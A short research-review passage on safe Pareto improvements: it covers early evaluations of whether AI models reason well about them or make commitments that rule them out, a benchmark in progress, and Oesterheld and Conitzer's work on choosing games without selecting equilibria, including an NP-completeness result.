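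Few results are available so far. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning*, describes a method for the tests and gives his rough view of which mistakes are unambiguous. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) mentions a brief report on whether models will make commitments that unwisely rule out safe improvements, but gives no failure rates. The Center also reports that it is building a benchmark of how well models understand these ideas, and that very limited staff capacity is slowing the work. DiGiovanni's impression in April was that models reasoned poorly about safe improvements even when given a lot of background material, though they could help with some tasks.

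*Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) examines how someone choosing a game for a group of agents can identify a better one without predicting which equilibrium the agents will reach. Finding a suitable improvement may be difficult even for capable agents. In their original work, Oesterheld and Conitzer proved that, under some assumptions about how representatives play, the search is NP-complete, which means that no known method can solve every large case quickly.
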